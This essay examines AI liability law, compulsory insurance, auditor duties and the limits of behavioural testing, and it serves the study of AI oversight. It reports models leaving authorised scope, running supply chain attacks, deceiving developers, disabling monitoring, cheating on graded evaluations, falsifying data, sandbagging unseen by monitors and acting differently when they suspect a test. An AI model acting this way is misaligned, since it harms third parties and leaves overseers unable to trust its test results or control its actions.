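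Weil prefers strict liability because it gives developers a stronger incentive to do safety research. A developer facing only negligence claims avoids liability once it adopts established practices, even if they don't work very well. A strictly liable developer pays for whatever harm remains, so it gains from inventing a better test. Critics worry that this would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly.

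### The European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove fault.

The directive also makes it harder for a company to benefit from withholding evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it. A developer can try to rebut these presumptions with good test records, but it has little evidence to offer if it never tested the product.

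Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The patient could therefore sue under the directive, but the hospital could not recover the cost of rebuilding its records. Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove it. A developer might use this defence for a hidden tendency that no existing test could reveal. The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and some sellers, but not to auditors.

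In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules, such as the hospital's, therefore depend on each country's own law.

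### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case over OpenAI's agents rests on two claims that don't depend on an injured customer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes both claims, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges under the state's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. He also calls the unsafe testing a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people that outweighs the conduct's social value.

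The legal theory rests on foreseeability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed safeguards while testing them, and used an environment the models could break out of. OpenAI had assured the public that its test environments were secure and its oversight constant. These assurances are declarations in the sense used earlier, so the suit will help show what a developer risks when it makes inaccurate declarations about itself.

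The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details of every incident. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count violations in other ways. The order to change practices could cost OpenAI far more.

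Public nuisance claims have a mixed record in cases like this. Local governments in California brought them against makers of lead paint, who settled in 2019 for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court rejected one in an opioid case in 2021. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, adds claims of negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

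No court had ruled on California's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state had singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published.

That reply raises a problem for supporters of liability. Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its report that internal agents had disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should investigate less or write less down. Liability alone may increase this temptation, but a duty to test and report, with penalties for concealment, would reduce it, as would the EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence.

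### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected payout is $50 million a year.

Now suppose a precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $250 million in expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society, but the developer would save only $25 million in expected payouts. If the developer considers only money, it will reject the precaution, even under strict liability and with no chance of escaping a lawsuit. Weil makes the general point in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm might be.

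The example assumes that the owners can lose only the company's assets. A company that investors value at a trillion dollars might lose most of that value in a catastrophe, which would give its owners a stronger reason for care than the example suggests. However, none of the lost value would go to the victims.

Weil's main remedy is punitive damages for near misses, cases in which a system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, where a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion in expected harm. Each of the hundred would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer and the company using the system would pay for the risk of catastrophe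 as well as the harm that occurred.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the defendant could have expected to cause. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average for all the compensable injuries. In the drug trial, where every injury is of the same type, S is $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million.

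The same idea would change the $50 billion developer's decision. It could never pay $450 billion of the harm, and 0.1% of that is $450 million a year. If a near miss has a 10% chance each year, a court would have to award $4.5 billion in punitive damages each time to make the developer's expected payments match the risk. With the earlier $50 million included, the developer would face the full $500 million, and the precaution would save it $250 million.

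If the yearly chance of a near miss is only 0.5%, however, the award would have to be $90 billion, which the company can't pay either. Weil concedes that his remedy works poorly when warning shots are unlikely. If a model behaves well until it can do enormous damage, courts would have no near miss to punish.

US law is also an obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Legislators could drop this requirement, but courts also hesitate to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, which legislators cannot override.

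Juries would also have to estimate the risk of something that did not happen. Weil wants evaluators to help by testing whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. The estimate should use only what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model. An honest audit from that time would be valuable evidence. Weil argues that regulators need similar estimates to write sensible rules, and have to make them earlier and with less information. This is true, but a regulator can revise a rule based on a bad estimate, while a developer may have to pay a $2 billion award because a jury made a bad estimate.

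### What compulsory insurance can and cannot change

Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. He still included it when he presented his framework at Harvard College (2026) in February. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead. The developer would pay for the risk up front, so even managers who underestimated the risk would face its cost.

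If the developer in the example had to insure the full $500 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $500 million a year. The precaution would lower it to $250 million, and the developer would gladly spend $100 million to save $250 million. Partial cover may not be enough:

| Money available for victims | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Does the developer buy it for $100m? |
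|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50bn (assets only) | $50m | $25m | $25m | No |
| $70bn (assets plus $20bn of cover) | $70m | $35m | $35m | No |
| $200bn | $200m | $100m | $100m | Breaks even |
| $500bn | $500m | $250m | $250m | Yes |

A $20 billion policy would be enormous for the insurance market, but it would not change the decision. The US nuclear industry's combined cover for an accident is around $16 billion, about 3% of the harm in the example. An insurer also has limited assets. One that promised $500 billion while holding $20 billion would have as little reason as the developer to care about losses beyond the $20 billion.

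The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with this problem in the nuclear industry by requiring operators to insure up to a limit and capping their liability beyond it. Weil opposes copying it for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. His objection is sound if the purpose is to prevent harm, but the case for a cap backed by a government fund is stronger if the purpose is to pay victims promptly.

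An insurer can lower a developer's premium for taking a precaution only if it can tell that the precaution is in place. It would have to inspect the developer or rely on someone who had, so insurance creates demand for audits. The duty to insure would also need to begin before deployment, because agents can cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

No premium can cover some of the other harms. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil gives the example of a laboratory whose progress pushes its rivals to hurry and take less care. A court could not reasonably hold the first laboratory liable for an accident at a rival.

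### Insurers and their audit standards

Insurers have set safety standards before. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay for the fires it caused. An insurer has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks, because it loses money if it underestimates a client's risk.

The AI Underwriting Company is trying to do something similar with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, effects on society, and data and privacy. An accredited auditor checks a company's controls, and technical testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by leaking data or taking actions it shouldn't. The tests recur every quarter, and the certificate lasts a year. A company that meets the standard can seek insurance for its agent. Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member,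 co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, and its staff contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing.

Other insurers concentrate on performance. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for underperforming AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses a model and then arranges a policy that can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected.

Agent M's developer could use such a policy to reassure customers about deleted files or a leaked database. These losses are small enough for insurers to cover and common enough that insurers can learn from the claims over time. Neither is true of a catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance. An insurer might collect premiums for decades without finding out whether the chance was really 1%, and by then the model would no longer be in use.

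Insurers may also prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Cyber insurance is another reason for caution, because researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded in 2021 that it had improved companies' security less than policymakers had hoped.

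How strict an insurer's standard is also depends on who bears the losses. In many insurance arrangements, one company designs and sells the policy while others provide the capital. If the designer earns fees on every sale and loses little on claims, it has a commercial reason to certify leniently.

### To whom an auditor owes a duty

An auditor owes its client a duty of care under their contract. People outside the contract have had much more difficulty holding auditors liable. The leading case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. It supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent money relying on the report and lost it.

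The court refused to let Ultramares sue for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Anyone might read a balance sheet, so one careless mistake could ruin an accounting firm. But the court left auditors liable to outsiders for fraud, which could include certifying something without a genuine belief that it was true.

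Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* in 1990. Caparo had bought shares in a company called Fidelity and then taken it over. Caparo alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts had shown a profit of £1.3 million when the company had made a loss. The judges held that the auditors owed no duty to investors deciding whether to buy shares, even if they already owned some. The legally required audit was meant to help the shareholders as a body supervise the directors.

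The purpose of an AI audit could matter just as much. If a law required audits in order to inform a company's board, an injured member of the public would probably have a weak claim against the auditor. The claim would be stronger if the law said that the purpose was to protect the public. The addressee matters as well. The sample opinion on Agent M is addressed to the developer's board and the agent's customers, so a customer who relied on it would have a much better argument than a stranger who found it online. An auditor could reduce its exposure to claims by addressing its report only to the board, but the report would then do less to build public trust.

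*Ultramares* and *Caparo* were about lost money, but courts are often more willing to find a duty when someone is physically hurt. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had encouraged people to rely on its endorsement, though it had not made or sold the shoes.

The breast-implant litigation against TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, shows how this can work on a large scale. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, as EU law required, and had inspected the company on visits PIP knew about in advance. French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010. PIP soon went into liquidation, and its compulsory insurance covered only patients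 treated in France, so women treated in other countries sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

One German patient argued that TÜV Rheinland would have found the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim, but ruled in 2020 that such a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. French courts contradicted one another for years before the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

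An AI auditor could easily end up in TÜV Rheinland's position. It might certify a company's procedures while the company hid the facts from it, and then face claims from victims because the company could no longer pay. The small non-profits that now do much of the auditing could pay very little.

Suppose a non-profit auditor has $5 million in assets, and a court would hold it liable to everyone harmed. By spending another $200,000 on examining raw logs, it could lower the yearly chance of the $500 billion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09%, preventing $50 million in expected harm. But the auditor's own expected payout, which is limited to its assets, would fall only from $5,000 to $4,500, so spending the $200,000 would save it just $500 in expected liability.

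Liability works better for smaller mistakes. If a poor audit carried a 2% chance of a $3 million claim, and a $20,000 check would halve that chance, the auditor would save $30,000 in expected damages and should pay for the check. Compulsory insurance of $20 million would also let the auditor compensate a customer whose loss exceeded the auditor's own assets, and the insurer would want to know how the auditor worked. But even with the policy, only $25 million would be available after a catastrophe, and the extra logs would reduce the expected payout by only $2,500.

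Staff at a non-profit may do the extra work anyway because they care about safety or their reputation, which this calculation leaves out. A threat of liability too weak to improve their work on catastrophes could still drive them out of auditing. The cost of defending one large lawsuit might close the organisation even if it won. Exempting auditors from liability altogether would also remove the incentive for ordinary care. A cap on damages for honest mistakes, with full liability for fraud and recklessness, seems a better compromise, as long as someone can also stop a careless auditor from working.

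### Whether an audit should protect the developer

Lawmakers can encourage audits by giving the audited developer some legal protection, often called a safe harbour. Under the March 2025 draft of California's SB 813, certification by a private body would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this near-total immunity would have covered companies that used the model as well as its developer.

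The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the bill would have stopped the family from suing either the company or the software's developer. The draft would also have discouraged companies from investigating a certified model, because knowing about a danger could make their misconduct look intentional. Certifiers competing for clients would have had a reason to lower their standards, and would have faced no penalty for bad work except losing their official designation. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

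Supporters argued, much as Hadfield and Clark do, that independent experts could keep up with AI better than traditional agencies could. A developer would accept the experts' standards in return for more legal certainty. This bargain is reasonable if the certifiers are good, but the public would suffer if they were not. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that a company could already show a court that it had met a sound standard, and that the court could disregard a poor one.

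The bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Under it, a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Legislators later dropped the presumption too.

Under the enacted law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, a company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make anyone liable. A law firm, writing on Mondaq, calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause may add little, since a court could probably have considered the audit without it. It also can't help anyone yet, because California has not identified the standards.

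The wording also doesn't require the audit to be favourable. If an auditor had warned that Agent M was using stray passwords and the developer had released it anyway, the injured patient's lawyer would show the report to the jury.

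## Whether tests can support a claim that a model is aligned

An auditor that could be sued over a wrong report has to work out how strong a claim its evidence supports. If Agent M, the coding agent from the earlier examples, stays within its permissions in a thousand tests, the auditor can report that result. The developer would much rather advertise an opinion that Agent M is aligned, but sceptics argue that no number of such tests could justify that opinion.

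Seth and Sankarapu's *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) points out that a model which hides a tendency during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Suppose one copy of Agent M ignores passwords that nobody gave it, while another collects them whenever it can, except when it suspects a test. Both pass all thousand tests, so the auditor can't tell from the results which copy the developer is selling. Another thousand tests won't help if the second copy recognises those too.

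Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is the wrong kind for the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that tests work well for many purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular ability. They object to using tests to support claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive.

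A result from December illustrates why tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That puts its true success rate on that network above about 78%, at 95% confidence, so an auditor could safely attest that the model has the ability. But AISI says its results show only the models' minimum capabilities. A model that failed all 12 times might still have succeeded with better tools or more computing time.

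### Comparing the rules with the available access

Seth and Sankarapu compared what 21 laws, standards and policies require with what outside evaluators can check. For each, they noted the explicit requirement, what would have to be true of a model for the requirement to mean anything, and what evidence the authorities accept. They also judged how much access a verifier would need, on a scale whose first four levels are, in increasing order: sending the model ordinary prompts, reading documents, seeing part of the model's internal activity, and full access to its weights and training data. A fifth level covers inspectors with state powers, as in China.

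They judged each row against the access that AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, another testing organisation, routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. A row was green if these evaluators could already check the claims, amber if they could do so under secure arrangements for deeper access, and red if they would need access that verifiers don't yet have at scale.

Seventeen of the rows are instruments from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a UN resolution, the developers' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. No row is fully green. Sixteen are amber, three are red, and the UN resolution has no score. The red rows are SB 1047, its successor SB 53, and the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and conformity assessment.

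Singapore's AI Verify scheme scored best, with part green and part amber. It mostly tests properties such as robustness and demographic bias against set metrics, and outsiders can rerun those tests. The tests would not reveal whether a model had a hidden objective.

The scoring involves a lot of judgment. SB 53 and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk are both coded as giving access to ordinary tests plus documents, yet one is rated red and the other amber. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also inferred much of what they treat as a legal claim. For example, they say SB 53 explicitly requires a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risk, and infer that such a report means little unless the developer can rule out early signs of loss of control. They concede that legislators may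 have wanted companies to follow accountable procedures, without expecting proof. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that existing laws demand something impossible, though the argument about the two copies of Agent M doesn't depend on it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced after the paper, fits the paper's description better because its licensed verifiers would have to judge risks that include a model evading its developer's control, and test scores cannot settle whether a model would do that.

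Two of the proposed remedies concern legal drafting. Legislators should state in the text what behavioural tests can and can't establish, and set different standards of proof for bounded abilities, where tests work, and for the absence of hidden tendencies. Both changes would take little effort, and they would stop a developer from presenting a good score as proof of more than the test shows.

### How much a thousand clean runs show

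Suppose Agent M oversteps its limits in a fraction p of sessions. The chance that n independent sessions contain no breach is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the auditor sets that chance at 5% and solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the breach rate is 0.3%. This may not reassure the customers of an agent that handles 100,000 sessions a day, because a true rate of 0.3% would mean 300 breaches daily. To support a limit of one breach per million sessions, the auditor would need about three million clean runs.

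The formula holds only if the runs are independent. If the developer wrote 50 tasks and ran each one 20 times, and the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the task, the auditor has closer to 50 independent observations than 1,000, and the bound would be nearer 6%.

It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Suppose instead that Agent M recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 100 runs show how it behaves when it thinks a session is real, and the bound for such sessions is about 3%, ten times higher. The table gives the bound for other rates of recognition.

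| Share of 1,000 tests that the agent recognises | Informative runs | 95% upper bound on breaches when it doesn't suspect a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | No bound |

This calculation is pessimistic, because an agent that notices a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case all 1,000 runs count. But the auditor usually can't tell whether the agent's behavior changed, and when it can't, it should quote the higher figure.

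### How often models notice that they are in a test

Evaluators use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it might be in a test. They mostly measure it by reading the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes figures from Apollo Research, which had three days to test a near-final version of the model for deception and sabotage in six environments. At the second-highest reasoning setting reported, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because evaluation awareness was so high and the testing time so short.

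OpenAI got a much lower figure by making its test resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one while another model simulated the computer's responses. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of these replays and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. When OpenAI asked a model to tell the real endings from the replays, the model mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time. Guessing would have given an error rate of 50%.

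Realistic tests therefore help a great deal. But an evaluator who wants to know what Agent M does with a stray password has to plant one, and a capable model may find that suspicious. Most employees' coding tasks contain no such temptation, so they give a model less reason for suspicion.

All these figures could be too low, because a model can notice that it is being tested without writing that down. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, makes this point about Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors. OpenAI also found that Astra, when prompted to underperform in tests, could do so without its monitors noticing.

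Some evidence counts against the pessimistic assumption. In the replays, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%. If Astra had behaved better only when it suspected a test, its advantage should have shrunk. The numbers are small, however, and the analysis can't remove cases where a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

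Even when a model is unaware that it is being tested, a modest number of tests can miss rare misconduct. In one of Apollo's environments, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100. An auditor that ran the same task only 500 times would have had a 43% chance of seeing no falsification by Astra. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that false labels would cause, it found no falsification in 20,000 runs. This puts the upper bound on the rate of falsification at 0.015%, but only for prompts that include such a warning, which few customers would write.

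### One model, very different rates

At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, compared with 48% for Sol. The test gives the model very hard or impossible hacking problems and places an easier, off-limits target nearby.

AISI got a different result when it simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so the agent could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 28 September. In a supply chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that others install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5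 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card gives earlier figures from the same evaluation. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%), although with so few cases the true rate could still be about 1.3%. The 12% and the 29.2% may not measure the same behaviour, so an auditor would have to define what counts as an attack before quoting either.

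| Test | Tester | What counts as overstepping | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard hacking tasks with a forbidden target planted nearby | OpenAI | Attacking the forbidden target | 0% | 55.4% |
| Office tasks after a second model has blocked an action | OpenAI | Trying to get round the block | 0% | 5% |
| Office tasks with warnings or access errors | OpenAI | Looking for another way past the barrier | 19% | 64% |
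| Simulated hacking exercise with internet access | AISI | Completing a supply chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The figures for OpenAI's tests in the table come from the highest reasoning setting, which is why Sol's score on the planted target is above the 48% in the launch announcement. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that Astra never exceeds its authority. The models' ranking also depends on the test, because Astra looks far more obedient than Sol in the first three rows and less obedient in the last. Differences in skill may explain part of that reversal, since a weaker model could attempt a supply chain attack and fail to complete it. In a later revision of the card, OpenAI warned that a score of zero on its planted-target test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

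AISI tested Astra without the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, so its rates don't describe what a customer would see. Astra also often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. This awareness could bias the result in the opposite direction from the one in the table of bounds, because a model that thinks no real person will suffer may attack more freely than it would on the real internet.

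But a model can be wrong in believing that its environment is simulated. According to AISI's summary in the card, other companies' models had declared parts of a real environment simulated in earlier incidents and then gone out of scope. During a routine test at AISI itself, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An auditor therefore can't simply discount bad behaviour in a simulation. The most useful finding for Agent M's customers may be that an explicit written scope greatly reduces overstepping but doesn't eliminate it.

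### When a model cheats on the test

Sometimes a model's cheating makes the measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

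METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have solved the task honestly gets no credit, and if it counts as success, the score includes skill at breaking the test. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard the score from any of these three rules as a robust measurement. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was roughly in line with other leading models.

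Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested, not only Sol, tried to cheat on at least some of its cybersecurity evaluations. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The criteria for an attestation about capability would have to include a rule for how to treat cheating, and the developer shouldn't be able to choose that rule after seeing the scores. For a claim that a model stays in scope, the cheating is part of the result, since AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope step towards the goal as cheating.

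METR took Sol's misconduct as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, because the misconduct was obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaves less in most of the company's own tests and reveals less in its written reasoning. The drop in misbehaviour could mean that Astra is better aligned or that it has learned to evade detection. Test scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, and METR says ordinary testing before release can't either, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

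### Looking inside the model and its training

Seth and Sankarapu's third remedy is to give evaluators evidence from inside the model. They propose three kinds:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts, for instance, whether a response is deceptive.
- In activation patching, a researcher replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input and watches whether the behaviour changes. This helps to show what the part does.
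- A comparison of the model before and after safety training can show whether the training produced the internal feature that supposedly makes it safe.

Such evidence could in principle distinguish the two copies of Agent M, because the copy that behaves well only under suspicion must somehow process that suspicion. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. That is good performance, but false alarms would still be a burden if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so somebody would have to read about ten false alarms for each real case.

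Seth and Sankarapu outline a pilot to find out whether outsiders can reproduce such results. The developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. An independent body would set pass marks in advance. A verifier would then repeat the analysis within a fixed limit on computing, using secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed. The verifier would publish the result even if the analysis failed. They think this is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the largest models, secure hardware can't yet run the full analysis without prohibitive overhead.

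Relying on probes could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. A probe that works in every trial might still be detecting something other than deception, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the best objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree and keeping the pilot voluntary until the methods have been shown to work. They say they would substantially revise their position if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. For now, an auditor could use internal evidence to look for problems, but a probe that finds nothing wouldn't justify claiming that the model has no hidden objective.

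An auditor could use training records to find out whether the test tasks, or close copies of them, were in the training data. OpenAI says that it built two of its tests of Astra's obedience after training had finished, and dated records would let an outsider confirm this. Records would also show whether the developer had penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, which could teach it to stop writing them down. METR counted OpenAI's decision not to do this to Sol as one of the company's better safety practices. These records help an auditor decide how much weight to give the model's test results, though they don't reveal what the model learned.

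### What an auditor can attest instead

Supporters of auditing can accept most of the sceptics' argument and still find plenty that an auditor could attest to. The most basic option is to confirm that the developer ran its tests as stated. The auditor would check that the developer tested the version it sells, reported every run, and applied the scoring rule it had announced. These are facts about what the developer did, so they don't depend on the model's motives. In the METR example, an auditor could attest that 11.3 hours was the correct result of the standard method, without endorsing it as a measure of Sol's real ability.

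A second option is to draw a conclusion about controls. If Agent M's alarm catches all 300 forbidden actions that the auditor stages, the same formula puts its miss rate below 1%. The auditor can multiply this by the earlier 3% bound on breaches only if the alarm catches the agent's real breaches as reliably as the staged ones. In that case, fewer than 0.03% of sessions contain a breach that nobody notices. But an agent that hides its behaviour from testers may also be good at hiding it from alarms.

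The main weakness of AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if the model is misaligned, is that it limits the risk only for as long as the safeguards hold. Seth and Sankarapu therefore see control as a complement to evidence about the model. In its report on Astra, AISI similarly warns that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

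The auditor could also give an opinion on whether the developer's safety case is sound. If the case for Agent M relied on 1,000 clean tests and assumed that the agent hadn't recognised them as tests, an auditor who found signs of recognition in half the transcripts would report that the assumption had failed.

Auditing real customer sessions partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the auditor picks them from the logs after the work is done and the agent has no test to notice. In OpenAI's original traffic, signs of awareness appeared in fewer than one task in a hundred. If 3,000 randomly chosen sessions contain no breach, the earlier bound of one in a thousand applies to logged sessions in that period, and the auditor doesn't have to guess how many of the 3,000 count. This evidence exists only after customers have started using the agent, and it can't show how the agent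 would respond to a temptation it didn't encounter. The auditor might also overlook a well-hidden breach in the logs.

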